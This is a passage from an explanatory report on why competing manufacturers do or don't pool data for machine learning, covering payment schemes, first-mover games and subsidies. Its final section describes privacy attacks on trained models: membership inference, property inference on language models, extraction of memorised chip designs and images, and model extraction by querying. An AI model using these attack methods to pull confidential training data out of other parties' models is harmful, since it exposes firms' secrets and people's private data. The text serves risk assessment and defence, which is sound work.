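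The bidding stops for a different reason if a better model also earns a firm more from its existing customers. In Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model, the same three firms each gain 59% if they all pool their data, while two that leave out the third gain only 53% each, so no firm wants to leave. An industry-wide agreement is therefore more likely to last where the model mainly cuts scrap or energy use than where it mainly wins orders from competitors.

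### Paying for contributions

A contract can also give everyone the full model and settle the differences in money. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It imagines the participants joining one after another, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For a group $N$ of $n$ firms, participant $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left(v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{\pi,i})\right)$$

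where $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of firms that came before $i$ in order $\pi$, and $v$ is the value that a group creates.

Suppose pump makers A, B and C each save €0.9 million a year when each trains a model on its own records. A and B have tested their pumps in clean water, and C has tested its in slurry. If A and B train together, each saves €1.2 million. If C trains with either of them, each partner saves €1.5 million, and if all three train together, each saves €1.8 million. The value of a group is the sum of its members' savings.

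When C joins first, it adds €0.9 million. When it joins one other firm, the total rises from 0.9 to 3.0, so it adds 2.1. When it joins last, the total rises from 2.4 to 5.4, so it adds 3.0. Each position is equally likely, so C's Shapley value is the average of these three amounts, €2.0 million. The same calculation gives A and B €1.7 million each.

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) examines a rule that pays each participant its Shapley value minus what it already gets from using the model. All three firms save €1.8 million, so A and B each pay €0.1 million and C receives €0.2 million, with no outside money needed. The paper compares this rule, which prioritizes fairness between participants, with another that aims to maximize total benefit.

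C is paid because its data are unusual, even though its own model is no better than the others'. But the calculation leaves out competition. If A and B use the shared model to enter the slurry market and C loses €1.3 million in profit there, C's €0.9 million improvement and €0.2 million payment add up to only €1.1 million. The firms could include competitive losses in $v$, but they would first have to agree on how many orders each would take from the others.

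They would also have to agree on how to measure the model. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two hospitals that want accurate diabetes predictions for different patients and so prefer different test data. A and C would likewise disagree over whether to test on data from clean water or slurry. Sim and colleagues instead measure how much a firm's data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which requires no test set. Their method assumes honest participants, and they say they would prefer a common test set if everyone could agree on one.

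Even an agreed measure of contribution can give different results for the same provider. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) points out that a provider's Shapley value changes with the particular sample it delivers, and proposes reporting the variance as well as the average. For failure logs the variance may be large, since one month's data might include three broken bearings and the next month's none.

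### Payments between competitors

Nguyen and colleagues build competition into the payments themselves. In their framework, called CoCoGen+, a central server estimates the error of each organisation's local model from the amount of data it trains on. For every pair, the organisation with the larger error pays the other

$$\text{payment} = \text{rate}\times\text{intensity of competition}\times\text{difference in error}$$

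Suppose one pump maker's error is 4 percentage points larger than its rival's, the intensity of competition between them is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate is €100,000 per point. The pump maker with the larger error pays its rival €200,000. If the two firms sold mostly in different countries and the intensity were 0.1, it would pay €40,000. The rival receives the full amount, so the payments sum to zero across the two firms.

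The rate has a ceiling, because an organisation that pays more per point than it earns from its rival's contribution would do better to leave. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with a 2014 Spanish law that required news aggregators to pay publishers for links and excerpts. Google News earned less in Spain than the fees would have cost, and it closed there.

Because of this ceiling, payments usually offset only part of the competitive loss. In simulations with ten organisations and moderate competition, they recovered about 28% to 35% of the benefit lost to competition. The chosen numbers imply a share of about 30%, because the payment rate was 90 and rivals earned an average of 300 in revenue from each unit of contribution. With strong competition, the recovered share ranged from 23% to 39% depending on the task.

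The simulations used invented economic values and covered a single round of training. A manufacturer would also want to know how the server determines the errors. If the server infers them from the number of records, a firm can earn money by adding worthless records.

### Weaker models and closed membership

Sim and colleagues propose rewarding contributors with models instead of cash, because there may be no obvious source for the money, the firms may never agree on the amounts, and some have valuable data but no funds. A central party trains a separate model for each participant. It adds random noise to the combined data, with more noise for participants with lower Shapley values, so those who contributed more get better models. At least one participant gets a model as good as the combined data allow. A further condition is that nobody should receive a worse model than it could train alone.

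This scheme resembles the equal-gain contract, since both limit what weaker contributors get back, but the two do not always favour the same firm. Among the three pump makers, C has the highest Shapley value and would get the best model. If C is also the competitor that A and B fear most, they have a reason to refuse the scheme even though it is fair. The scheme also needs someone who can keep the full model from the participants. In ordinary federated learning, the coordinator sends the merged model to every participant after each round, so even a weak contributor has it.

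Firms that add noise to protect their data contribute less information, which complicates rewards of either kind. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) observes that participants accept weaker privacy only for a guaranteed higher reward, and proposes valuing each firm's contribution after the firm has added noise. A pump maker that added more noise would therefore get a weaker model than a rival that had as much data but added less.

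The simplest rule gives the model only to firms that contribute. This stops complete free-riding, but one member can still lose out to another. A market leader's closest rival can contribute a modest set of records and catch up. Nguyen and colleagues describe a stricter scheme by Chen and co-workers, in which no member may contribute to a competitor or to a competitor's supporters. This would protect a pump maker from its rivals but also cut it off from the firms whose records most resemble its own.

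### Rivals with a stronger common competitor

The terms two firms will accept may change when a much stronger third firm sells to the same customers. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) study two retailers that each know something different about every customer. A neutral mediator can combine what they know and decide how much to pass on. Prices are fixed, and a customer who gets the right offer from several sellers picks one at random.

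Suppose 100 customers arrive. Both retailers would make the right offer to 54, only retailer 1 to 16, only retailer 2 to 24, and neither to 6. Without sharing, retailer 1 sells to 43 customers on average and retailer 2 to 51. If they share everything, both always make the right offer and sell to 50 each, so retailer 2 refuses. But the mediator can instead reveal information about only the 6 customers whom neither would have served, so that each retailer gains 3 sales and loses none.

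If a dominant firm that always makes the right offer also competes, the retailers sell to 26 and 30 customers without sharing. With full sharing, every customer has three suitable sellers, and each retailer sells to about 33. Retailer 2 now gains from the deal it refused before, because retailer 1 takes many of its extra sales from the dominant firm.

Two medium-sized pump makers that both lose orders to a market leader might reason the same way. However, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove this effect only for cases in which the two firms' combined data identify exactly what each customer wants. When the data leave some doubt, they found cases in which sharing helps only if the dominant firm is absent. Two well-informed sellers may both offer the product a customer most likely wants, when they would serve more customers by offering different ones.

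### Why data are hard to price

All these contracts require an estimate of what a firm's data are worth, which a buyer can't easily make in advance. Kenneth Arrow (1962) wrote in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it without paying. If a pump maker lets a rival inspect its failure logs before they agree on a price, the rival may learn enough that it no longer wants to buy them.

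Arrow suggested that buyers might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. But a firm with exceptionally good logs would then get an average price and might prefer to keep them. If the firms with the best logs withdrew, the average quality of the remaining logs would fall.

Training data are somewhat easier to sell than the inventions Arrow had in mind, because a competitor who inspects them can't memorise a million vibration readings the way it could remember a clever design. A neutral party could train a trial model on the data and tell the buyer only how much the error fell. But if the seller learns that the improvement was large, it can infer that the buyer's own model is poor.

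*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating such an inspection. The seller shows an invention to AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that outsiders cannot read or tamper with. The agents then decide whether to disclose the invention and release payment. In the theoretical model, this reduces the seller's risk and can remove it. Because agents make mistakes, the proposal caps their spending and sets thresholds for accepting a deal, which preserve most of the benefit. For failure logs, the agents would also have to judge whether the dates and labels are right, which may take an engineer who knows the machines.

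### How steel mills traded know-how

Engineers at rival firms have sometimes shared know-how without payment. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. The sample included the four largest producers, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which others had named as an exception. Managers at every firm except Quanex said their firms routinely traded secret process know-how, in some cases with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

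The managers expected know-how in return. Those at both Bayou Steel and Chaparral said that exchange "must be reciprocal", although nobody kept accounts. An engineer with a problem phoned someone at another mill, who judged from the questions whether the caller would be worth asking for help later. The caller could test the advice at once. These exchanges avoided much of Arrow's problem because each favour was small and bad advice ended the relationship.

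In von Hippel's explanation of the behaviour, $R$ is the profit a firm still earns from a piece of know-how after a rival has it too, and $\Delta R$ is the extra profit from keeping it exclusive. If two firms swap equally valuable pieces, each earns $2R$. If neither shares, each earns $R + \Delta R$. Swapping is more profitable when $R$ exceeds $\Delta R$, which is likely when a competent engineer could work out the same solution in a few weeks.

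The balance can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they usually traded know-how freely, stopped before a competition for an important government contract, and resumed once someone had won it. Engineers also misjudged the value of what they knew. One mill earned an extra $140 per ton because only it could roll a certain shape. That ended when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

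Von Hippel's evidence comes from interviews at eleven firms, and he could not check the firms' accounts of their trades. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the others and that its real competitors, makers of specialty steel, normally kept their methods secret. In pilot interviews, he found that trading was common among makers of waferboard, a wood panel similar to plywood, and rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators.

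A pump maker's engineers might well tell a rival how to stop a cutter from chattering in a particular alloy. They are less likely to share ten years of failure logs, because a competitor cannot reproduce them in a few weeks, which makes $\Delta R$ large. Firms in the oil and chemical industries told von Hippel that they preferred formal licences and sales for know-how that valuable.

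## Why no firm wants to contribute first

The American steel engineers traded know-how in small favours, so whoever helped first risked little more than an hour on the phone. A pump maker that shares ten years of failure logs with a rival risks much more. Before it can hand them over, its engineers have to find the files, convert them to a common format and check the failure dates, and its lawyers have to draft terms. If the rival then backs out, the pump maker has wasted the money it spent on this work, and the rival may already have seen the records.

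### Contributing early, leading the market and entering it early

The first firm to contribute data takes on extra cost and risk, known as the first-mover disadvantage. According to Frontier Economics' *Increasing access to data across the economy* (2021), a report for the UK government, the provider bears the upfront costs of sharing, while the users of the data and wider society capture at least some of the benefits. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a further risk in schemes that give rewards only once the shared model reaches a target accuracy. A firm that joins at the start may wait longer for its reward than one that joins just before the target is reached, and may never get it.

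The firm that leads its market has a different reason to hold back, which is that pooling data would weaken its competitive position no matter who contributes first. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations, the firm with the most data proposes a group first, but it loses nothing by doing so. If any invited firm declines, the group does not form, and the proposer can suggest another.

Business researchers more often write about first-mover advantage, which Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) traces it to three sources: a lead in technology, early access to scarce assets, and customers who find it costly to switch. The paper also lists disadvantages, two of which apply to data sharing. Later contributors can reuse the file format and contracts that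 the first one paid for, and they can see whether the shared model works before spending anything.

The advantages of moving first apply less well to contributing data. The first contributor may persuade the others to adopt its file format, which saves it some conversion work. But contributing failure logs early does not tie customers to its pumps or stop a rival from collecting its own logs.

### Two reasons for waiting

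Suppose pump makers A and B each decide whether to contribute data without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented and in millions of euros. A firm that waits while its rival contributes can use a model trained only on the rival's records, but that model does not work very well for the firm's own pumps.

| | B contributes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A 4, B 4 | A −2, B 1 |
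| A waits | A 1, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If A thinks B will contribute with probability $p$, contributing earns A an average of $4p - 2(1-p)$ million euros and waiting earns it $p$ million. Contributing is better when $p$ is above 0.4. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If both expect the other to wait, both wait, although each would have been €4 million better off if both had contributed.

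Suppose A and B can share records through a common folder, and either firm can download the other's files without adding its own. A firm that does this can train a model on both firms' records and keep the model to itself, so it ends up better off than if both had contributed.

| | B contributes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A 4, B 4 | A −2, B 5 |
| A waits | A 5, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

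For every possible $p$, waiting now earns A more on average ($5p$) than contributing does ($4p - 2(1-p)$). Even if A were certain that B would contribute, it would earn 5 by waiting and 4 by contributing. This is a free-riding problem, with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

A credible promise from B therefore solves the assurance problem but not the free-riding problem, and the same is true of insurance. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, studied choices that become more attractive as more people make them, such as joining a telephone network. Park (2003) explains in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities* that they showed a government can insure early adopters in case too few others follow. If the insurance works, it costs the government nothing, because enough others follow and there are no claims to pay.

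Suppose a ministry promises €3 million to any pump maker that contributes alone, which turns its loss of €2 million into a gain of €1 million. In the assurance problem, contributing is then better whatever the rival does, so both firms contribute and the ministry pays nothing. In the free-riding problem, a firm that expects its rival to contribute still gains more by waiting (€5 million) than by contributing (€4 million). One firm may therefore contribute while the other waits, in which case the ministry has to pay.

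### When both would gain and neither starts

In the assurance problem, A could contribute first and let B see it. B would then earn 4 by following and 1 by waiting, so it would follow, and A can work this out in advance. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can similarly stay stuck with a poor technical standard when a better one is available. They found that it cannot if all firms have the same preferences and complete information, but that it can if information is incomplete. They call this outcome excess inertia.

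A pump maker seldom knows its rival's payoffs. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B would follow and a 40% chance that B would take the records and train alone. Contributing first earns A an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = €1.6 million. But if A also thinks there is a 50% chance that B will contribute first, waiting earns A an average of 0.5 × 4 = €2 million, so A waits. B may reason the same way, and then neither contributes, even though each would have followed the other.

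Farrell and Saloner also considered how far communication can overcome this inertia. An informal promise from B would give A little assurance. B benefits from A's records whether or not it plans to contribute its own, so it has a reason to encourage A either way.

Firms may also hold back their data to see whether a more lucrative use turns up, which Frontier Economics calls the option value of data. A pump maker that has given its logs to a rival can no longer sell anyone exclusive access to them.

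Theories of adoption only partly fit competing manufacturers, because they assume that each new member makes joining more attractive for everyone else. In the earlier example with three equal pump makers, the two that had pooled their records did better without the third. A sharing group may therefore stay small because its members do not want to admit more rivals, rather than because outsiders are afraid to join.

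### Committing at the same time

If a contract takes effect only when both firms sign, neither firm can end up contributing alone. Either both contribute and earn 4 each, or the contract lapses and both earn nothing. If the firms honour the contract, it also prevents free-riding, because a firm that does not sign receives no records to train on.

If a contract between ten pump makers needs all ten signatures, any of them can block it, including the market leader. Requiring only six removes that veto, but firms will then be tempted to let others sign if they can buy the model later from a vendor or join on the same terms once it has been shown to work. The contract has a better chance if its members can keep the model from outsiders, because firms that don't sign will then face stronger competitors.

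Insurance is harder to design when the organiser does not know how many firms want to join, because it cannot tell in advance when to pay out. Park proposes charging every member a fixed fee and splitting a fixed prize among them, which compensates members when few others join. Suppose an organiser invites ten pump makers, charges each member €100,000 and offers a prize of €600,000. If only three join, each comes out €100,000 ahead. If six join, they break even, and if all ten join, each pays a net €40,000. Park shows that a suitable fee and prize can secure the highest participation possible without a subsidy, at no expected cost to the organiser. But in Park's model firms that stay out get nothing, so the result does not cover free-riding.

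Even a signed contract does not ensure good data, since a firm may deliver its logs late or without failure dates. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) deals with organisations that cannot easily sell their data, such as hospitals, and makes each transfer conditional on one in return. Each pair exchanges records one for one, up to the amount the smaller contributor provides. In the earlier example, the pump makers with 700 and 300 records would each hand over 300, and a firm that offered nothing would get nothing. Under the earlier assumptions for very similar pumps, the larger firm's profit would fall by about 0.6%, compared with 4.3% under full pooling. It would still have a slight reason to refuse, even though it would no longer give more records than it received. The firms could further limit the risk that one side fails to deliver by exchanging 50 records at a time, so that neither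 was ever owed more than 50.

Firms can also give their data to an intermediary instead of to each other. *Data Station* (2023) proposes a data escrow, a system that runs approved computations on data from several owners without requiring them to share it with one another. Such an escrow could delay training until every firm had delivered its data.

Suppose €1.2 million of the lone contributor's €2 million loss comes from preparing the data, and the rest from the rival's use of the data. With the escrow, a lone contributor loses only the €1.2 million, and a firm that waits gains nothing. Contributing is then worthwhile in both the assurance and the free-riding problem if the chance that the rival also contributes is above about 23%. Some risk remains because the firm still has to clean its files before it knows whether its rival will do the same.

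### Founders' rights

Organisers can also reward firms that join early, for example with a better model, a lower fee or a say in the rules. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) called timing an important and largely unaddressed issue in joint data projects.

Chen and colleagues argue that early contributors deserve more because they take a greater risk and encourage firms that are waiting to see what happens. But a simple penalty for lateness can drive useful firms away. Suppose two firms' data are worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so an equal split gives each firm 0.5. If one firm joins four periods late and the rule divides its share by five, it gets 0.1, which is less than its data are worth alone, so it has no reason to join.

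One of their two alternatives treats each period as a separate collaboration between the firms then taking part. Suppose three pump makers, A, B and C, have data worth 1 individually, 3 for any pair and 6 for all three together. A and B join at the start, and C joins halfway through. In the first half, A and B receive 1.5 each, and suppose the rule credits C with 1, the value of its data alone. In the second half, all three receive 2 each. If both halves count equally, A and B end up with 1.75 each and C with 1.5. C is still better off than on its own, but it would have received 2 by joining at the start. The rewards are models of different quality, so they need not add up to 6.

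Two of their rules limit founders' rights. A firm whose data add nothing gets no reward, however early it joins. If two firms each hold data without which the model is useless, they get the same reward no matter when each joins. This second rule keeps latecomers with essential data from refusing to join, but it also gives such a firm, which may well be the market leader, less reason to join early.

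The method also requires that firms' data be worth at least as much together as separately. This assumption may fail if the firms measure value in profit, because pooling can lower the combined profit of close rivals that compete on price. Chen and colleagues also assume that the submitted data is accurate. A reward for speed could encourage firms to send logs before anyone has checked them.

### Paying for the first round

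Governments can pay part of the cost of contributing. In the assurance problem, a firm needs at least a 40% chance that its rival will also contribute before contributing is worthwhile, and a grant of €1 million to every contributor would lower that to 20%. In the free-riding problem, the same grant would achieve nothing, because a firm that was certain its rival would contribute would earn €5 million whether or not it contributed itself.

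A grant's effect depends heavily on when it is paid. Catena-X's *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* (2026) describes a German programme for firms in the automotive supply chain. Each firm can receive up to €15,000 for joining the Catena-X data space and exchanging certificates, and up to €15,000 more for a second use, such as tracing parts. The programme pays only after a firm has verifiably exchanged data with at least one supply-chain partner. If the €1 million grant in the assurance problem came with such a condition, it would lower the required probability only to 33%, because a firm that contributed alone would not receive it. But the condition also prevents firms from collecting money for data that nobody uses.

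Catena-X starts with low-risk data such as quality certificates, which customers demand anyway. Suppliers already upload the same certificates to one customer portal after another, and the programme lets them do it once. They also get a working connection and a standard contract that may make later exchanges cheaper. However, a firm cannot tell from a rival's certificates whether that rival would share its failure logs. According to Twin City Hub's *Data Exchange in Manufacturing* (2026), the programme aims to connect up to 800 companies by the end of 2026. Large car makers are also increasingly making participation a condition of new supply contracts, which is pressure that one pump maker cannot put on another.

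The EU has offered money for finding ways to pool enough manufacturing data for authorised developers to train generative AI models, which is closer to joint training. The call for proposals, *Data Space for Manufacturing* (2025), came from HaDEA, the EU's digital funding agency, and closed in March 2026.

A vendor can also bear the early cost. Siemens plans to invest more than €1 billion in industrial AI over three years. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that Siemens has persuaded companies to share data in return for access to its model and the chance to request new uses. Each company deals with Siemens, so it does not have to wait for its rivals to sign. But the competitive loss remains if those rivals use the same model.

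### Evidence from schemes that stalled

Evidence that data-sharing schemes stall because nobody will contribute first is thin. BCG Henderson Institute's *The Benefits of Data Sharing Now Outweigh the Risks* (2024) says companies see the value and the risk of sharing "but rarely an incentive to be first movers". This is a consultancy's general judgement, not a documented case. The European Commission, quoted in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (2024), attributes limited sharing between companies to a lack of economic incentives, including the fear of losing a competitive edge. That fear would remain even if all firms contributed at once.

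Frontier Economics describes two cases with other causes. In Copenhagen, where Hitachi was helping to set up a marketplace for city data, interviews showed that organisations looking for data knew which problems they wanted to solve but not which raw data would help. In Britain, firms in key markets failed to develop common standards for sharing customer data with third parties. The government attributed this to established firms having to bear the costs while their customers and new competitors got most of the benefits. Those firms had little to gain even if everyone took part, so a promise that others would join would not have persuaded them.

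The International Data Spaces Association, which runs the German programme, says there is still limited evidence on what explains slow adoption. Failed attempts may also go unrecorded. Lieberman points out that histories of new markets often begin with the first successful firm and leave out pioneers that failed. Similarly, if two pump makers discussed a data pool and then dropped it, there may be no public trace. To find out why it failed, a researcher would have to ask whether the reluctant firm would have signed if its rival had delivered data first.

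## What can leak from pooled data and from a trained model

Even if two pump makers handed over their failure logs at the same moment, each would have to consider what the other could learn from its logs. Users learn something from almost any useful model, so IP leakage needs a precise definition. A firm's secret has leaked if an outsider learns it and would not have learned it if the firm had not shared its data. This excludes anything a rival could have found in a textbook, in its own tests, or by buying a pump and measuring it.

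People can copy the raw data, draw conclusions from side information such as file names, or recover information from the finished model. A model update can also leak information. In *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used an intercepted update to infer whether a participant's chip images showed 32 nm or 90 nm technology.

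### Copied files and side information

Copying a design from a data pool takes no special skill. If a pump maker shares the CAD model of an impeller, a partner's engineer can open it and read off the blade angles, the alloy and the tolerances. The pump maker can restrict who may open the file, but it cannot check what happens to copies on another firm's computers.

Firms that share nothing with rivals lose files too. According to Nebraska MEP's *AI Security and Safety for Manufacturers*, a briefing from a public advisory programme, manufacturers most often lose control of their data through their own staff, who paste drawings, price quotes or customer details into free chatbots. Some vendors also train their models on whatever customers submit. The briefing gives no figures, so this risk is hard to compare with the risk of a data pool.

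Side information such as file names can be revealing even if nobody opens the files. A name like `impeller_duplex_slurry_v14_test212.csv` suggests that the pump maker is developing a slurry pump in duplex stainless steel, has reached the fourteenth version and has run more than 200 tests. According to *Connected Vehicle AI*, a guide for the car industry by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calibration tables and battery degradation curves can reveal core intellectual property. The guide also says that competitors may be able to infer product strategy, costs or supply limits by combining datasets that contain only aggregated figures.

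Firms can rename their files, but they may have to disclose how many records they have, because the equal-gain contract and several of the payment schemes described earlier depend on it. If a pump maker's slurry tests rise from 40 to 400 in a year, a rival that sees the count can guess that a new product is coming. A neutral party could keep the counts confidential, but a rival might still work them out from the payments.

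### Was this record in the training set?

A trained model contains only parameters, not files, so an attacker has to work from its behaviour. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, from black-box access, where it can only send queries and see the answers. Customers of a vendor's online service usually have black-box access. In ordinary federated learning, every partner receives the whole model and so has white-box access.

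Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Models usually make slightly smaller errors on examples they trained on than on new ones. But a small error may also mean that the record is easy to predict. To tell these apart, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. One common method calculates

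$$\Lambda = \frac{p(e \mid \text{record in the training set})}{p(e \mid \text{record not in the training set})}$$

where $e$ is the target model's error on the record. Suppose the shadow models that trained on a vibration log have an average error of 2.0 units on it, and the others have an average of 2.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the target model's error is 2.0, $\Lambda$ is about 7.4, so this error is 7.4 times as likely if the log was in the training set.

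Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested such attacks on models that forecast electricity use. Hourly electricity readings resemble a machine log more than text or photographs do. Each model trained on 20 Portuguese households and predicted the next 20 hours from the previous 100. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best attack recognised just under 7% of individual records. When the attackers combined all the records from each household, the best attack recognised, on average, 73% of the households in the training set with no false alarms. Against an older type of forecasting model, the best result was 38%.

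These results assume that the attacker can train shadow models on data from the households it is asking about. When Johansson and colleagues allowed only data from other households, no attack recognised more than 13%. They also tried dozens of attack variants and could see which worked best because they knew the right answers, which a real attacker would not. Attacks became less successful as the number of households grew, so a model that several firms train together may reveal less about each machine than one firm's own model.

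Even when an attack has a low false-alarm rate, most of the records it flags can be false alarms. If a rival tested 10,000 logs, of which 100 were in the training set, the attack on individual records would correctly identify about 7 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 10 of the others.

The attacker also needs a copy of the log to test whether the model was trained on it. A rival that already has a log from a particular pump learns only that its competitor has it too, which is seldom very useful. Whether a record was in the training data matters more when that fact is itself secret, as it often is in drug discovery. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a molecule is in a company's training data, the company is probably researching it.

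Researchers tried to identify the molecules used to train models that predict molecular properties, using only the models' outputs and similar data. One model had trained on 859 molecules to predict which could pass from the blood into the brain. The attack identified 23 of them with no false positives, compared with about 2 by guessing, and adding a second attack raised the total to 53. Of the 23, 21 belonged to the rarer class, those that cannot pass. Attacks identified a smaller share of the molecules in larger datasets. Models that represent a molecule as a network of atoms and bonds leaked least and were among the most accurate.

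A rival can use this attack on molecules because it can list candidates and test each one. It could do the same with a few hundred plausible alloys, but not with impeller shapes. If a shape has 20 dimensions and each can take ten values, there are $10^{20}$ candidates, which is too many to test.

The vulnerability of rare molecules suggests that pump makers' rare records may be vulnerable too. Those records are the logs that end in a failure, which are also the most important for training a shared model.

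### What is true of the whole dataset?

Property inference is an attack that estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of failure logs that come from seawater pumps. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank that shares a model for choosing which customers to phone. A competitor might be able to infer from the model how many of the bank's customers default on their loans, which the bank never meant to disclose. They trace the method to a 2015 attack by Ateniese and co-workers, who trained shadow models on datasets with different known properties and then learned to recognise the property from a model's parameters. The method can take hundreds or thousands of shadow models.

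Models that generate text can be much easier to attack. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) further trained three language models on conversations between patients and doctors, using versions of the dataset in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then gave each model the opening of a conversation, let it write thousands of continuations and counted how many of the invented patients were women. For models trained to continue whole conversations, the estimated share of women was off by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points on average. In a further test on one model, 500 generated texts were enough to get within two points.

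When the models were trained only to write the doctor's reply, the same attack was off by as much as 47 points, because patients mostly reveal their sex in their own messages. Attackers who trained shadow models on similar conversations of their own usually did better. They compared how often certain words appeared, and their average errors were between 7 and 11 points with two of the three language models.

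Medical conversations are a long way from milling programs, but a partner in a joint model has an advantage that the attackers in this experiment lacked. It knows its own contribution and can subtract it. Suppose two pump makers pool 1,000 records, and the one with 400 knows that 10% of its own come from seawater pumps. If it estimates from the shared model that 34% of all the records do, it can calculate its rival's share:

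$$\frac{0.34 \times 1000 - 0.10 \times 400}{600} = 50\%$$

A two-point error in the estimate for the pool would change this result by only 3.3 points, so the rival has revealed how much of its business may be in seawater pumps. With ten firms in the pool, the same subtraction gives only an average for the other nine, unless one of them joins or leaves and somebody compares the model before and after the change.

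### Can the model reproduce a design?

Memorisation means that a model has stored training examples closely enough to reproduce them. An extraction attack recovers those examples from the model. Extraction is mainly a danger with models that generate text, images or designs, because a model that outputs only the probability of a bearing failure cannot output a drawing.

In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model would reproduce real chip designs. They further trained an existing language model on a public dataset plus 703 modules from their own chip projects, written in the hardware language Verilog. They then gave the model the training instructions, which named each module and its inputs and outputs, and compared the code it wrote with the originals. A formal checking program compared how each generated circuit and its original behaved at their connections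 and memory elements. On average, 32% of these points matched, and the share ranged from 18% to 47% across 27 combinations of settings. With the leakiest settings, 38% of the generated modules were also structurally similar to the originals.

Not all of this similarity came from the secret designs. In a separate test with reworded instructions and ten attempts per module, the best model produced a version that matched at least 80% of the points for 40% of the modules. A model that had never seen the in-house designs did so for 29% under the same settings. Only the difference, about 11 percentage points, is leakage by the definition used here. Wang and colleagues explain that most of their components follow earlier designs to some degree, and that the public dataset or the original language model may already have covered those designs. The reworded instructions are relevant because an outsider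 would seldom know the exact ones used in training.

How easily an attacker can extract training examples depends heavily on the type of model. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes an attack on models that build an image piece by piece. Given part of each original, the models reproduced up to 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. In an earlier attack on a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise, the attackers had to generate 175 million images to find 50 training images. Attackers can also extract data other than text and images. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), they recovered long DNA sequences from the outputs of Evo 2, a published genomic model.

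When a model gives an accurate answer, it may have memorised that case or learned the general relation behind it, and the digits can help show which. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) explains that the third significant figure of a measured molecular property usually lies within the measurement noise, so nobody can generally predict it from the molecule's structure. A model that keeps giving the published third figure must have memorised it. Pump makers could apply the same test. Suppose a test bench accurate to half a percentage point recorded an impeller's efficiency as 81.37%. A model that predicts about 81% may have learned how blade shape affects flow, but one that gives 81.37%, and the exact recorded figures for many other impellers, has memorised the test reports.

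### When no record leaks but the know-how does

Suppose a shared model recommends cutting speeds. One pump maker has spent years learning to mill a 30 mm bore in a difficult alloy to within 0.02 mm. Its rival enters the alloy and the diameter, follows the recommendation and reaches the same tolerance that afternoon. By the definition above, a secret has leaked, because the rival now knows a cutting speed that it would not otherwise have known. This is true even though the rival has never seen a drawing or a milling program, and perhaps no attack could recover one.

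A leaked record shows a rival what the firm has done, for example which part it milled and for whom, while transferred know-how lets the rival do the same work itself. A secrecy technique can in principle keep records from leaking and leave the model useful, because the rival doesn't need to know whose part it was. It cannot block the transfer of know-how and still leave the model useful, because the rival joined to get better answers than its own model gives. Where the improvement comes from the other firm's experience, the rival gains that know-how by using the answers.

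The rival can also ask about one speed after another and plot the results. With a simple model, a few questions reveal everything. If the predicted deviation from the target size is

$$y = w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 f + w_3 d$$

where $s$ is the cutting speed, $f$ the feed rate and $d$ the depth of cut, then four well-chosen queries give four equations, which determine all four weights. Yang and colleagues call this model extraction and cite a 2016 demonstration on linear and logistic regression. Blurring the answers would make it harder, but the question a rival asks to learn the best speed is the same one it asks to mill a part. If the answer is too vague to reveal the know-how, it is also too vague to reach the tolerance.

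Firms can protect more of their know-how by choosing a different task for the model. A model that warns when a milling machine's spindle bearing is about to fail can help two competing pump makers without recommending any cutting speeds. It passes on know-how about bearings, and pump makers seldom compete on how well they maintain their milling machines.

In the inequality from the first section, the cost of transferred know-how belongs in the competitive loss $C$. If a manager also includes it in $D$, the damage from a leak, the firm counts it twice and may refuse a profitable deal.

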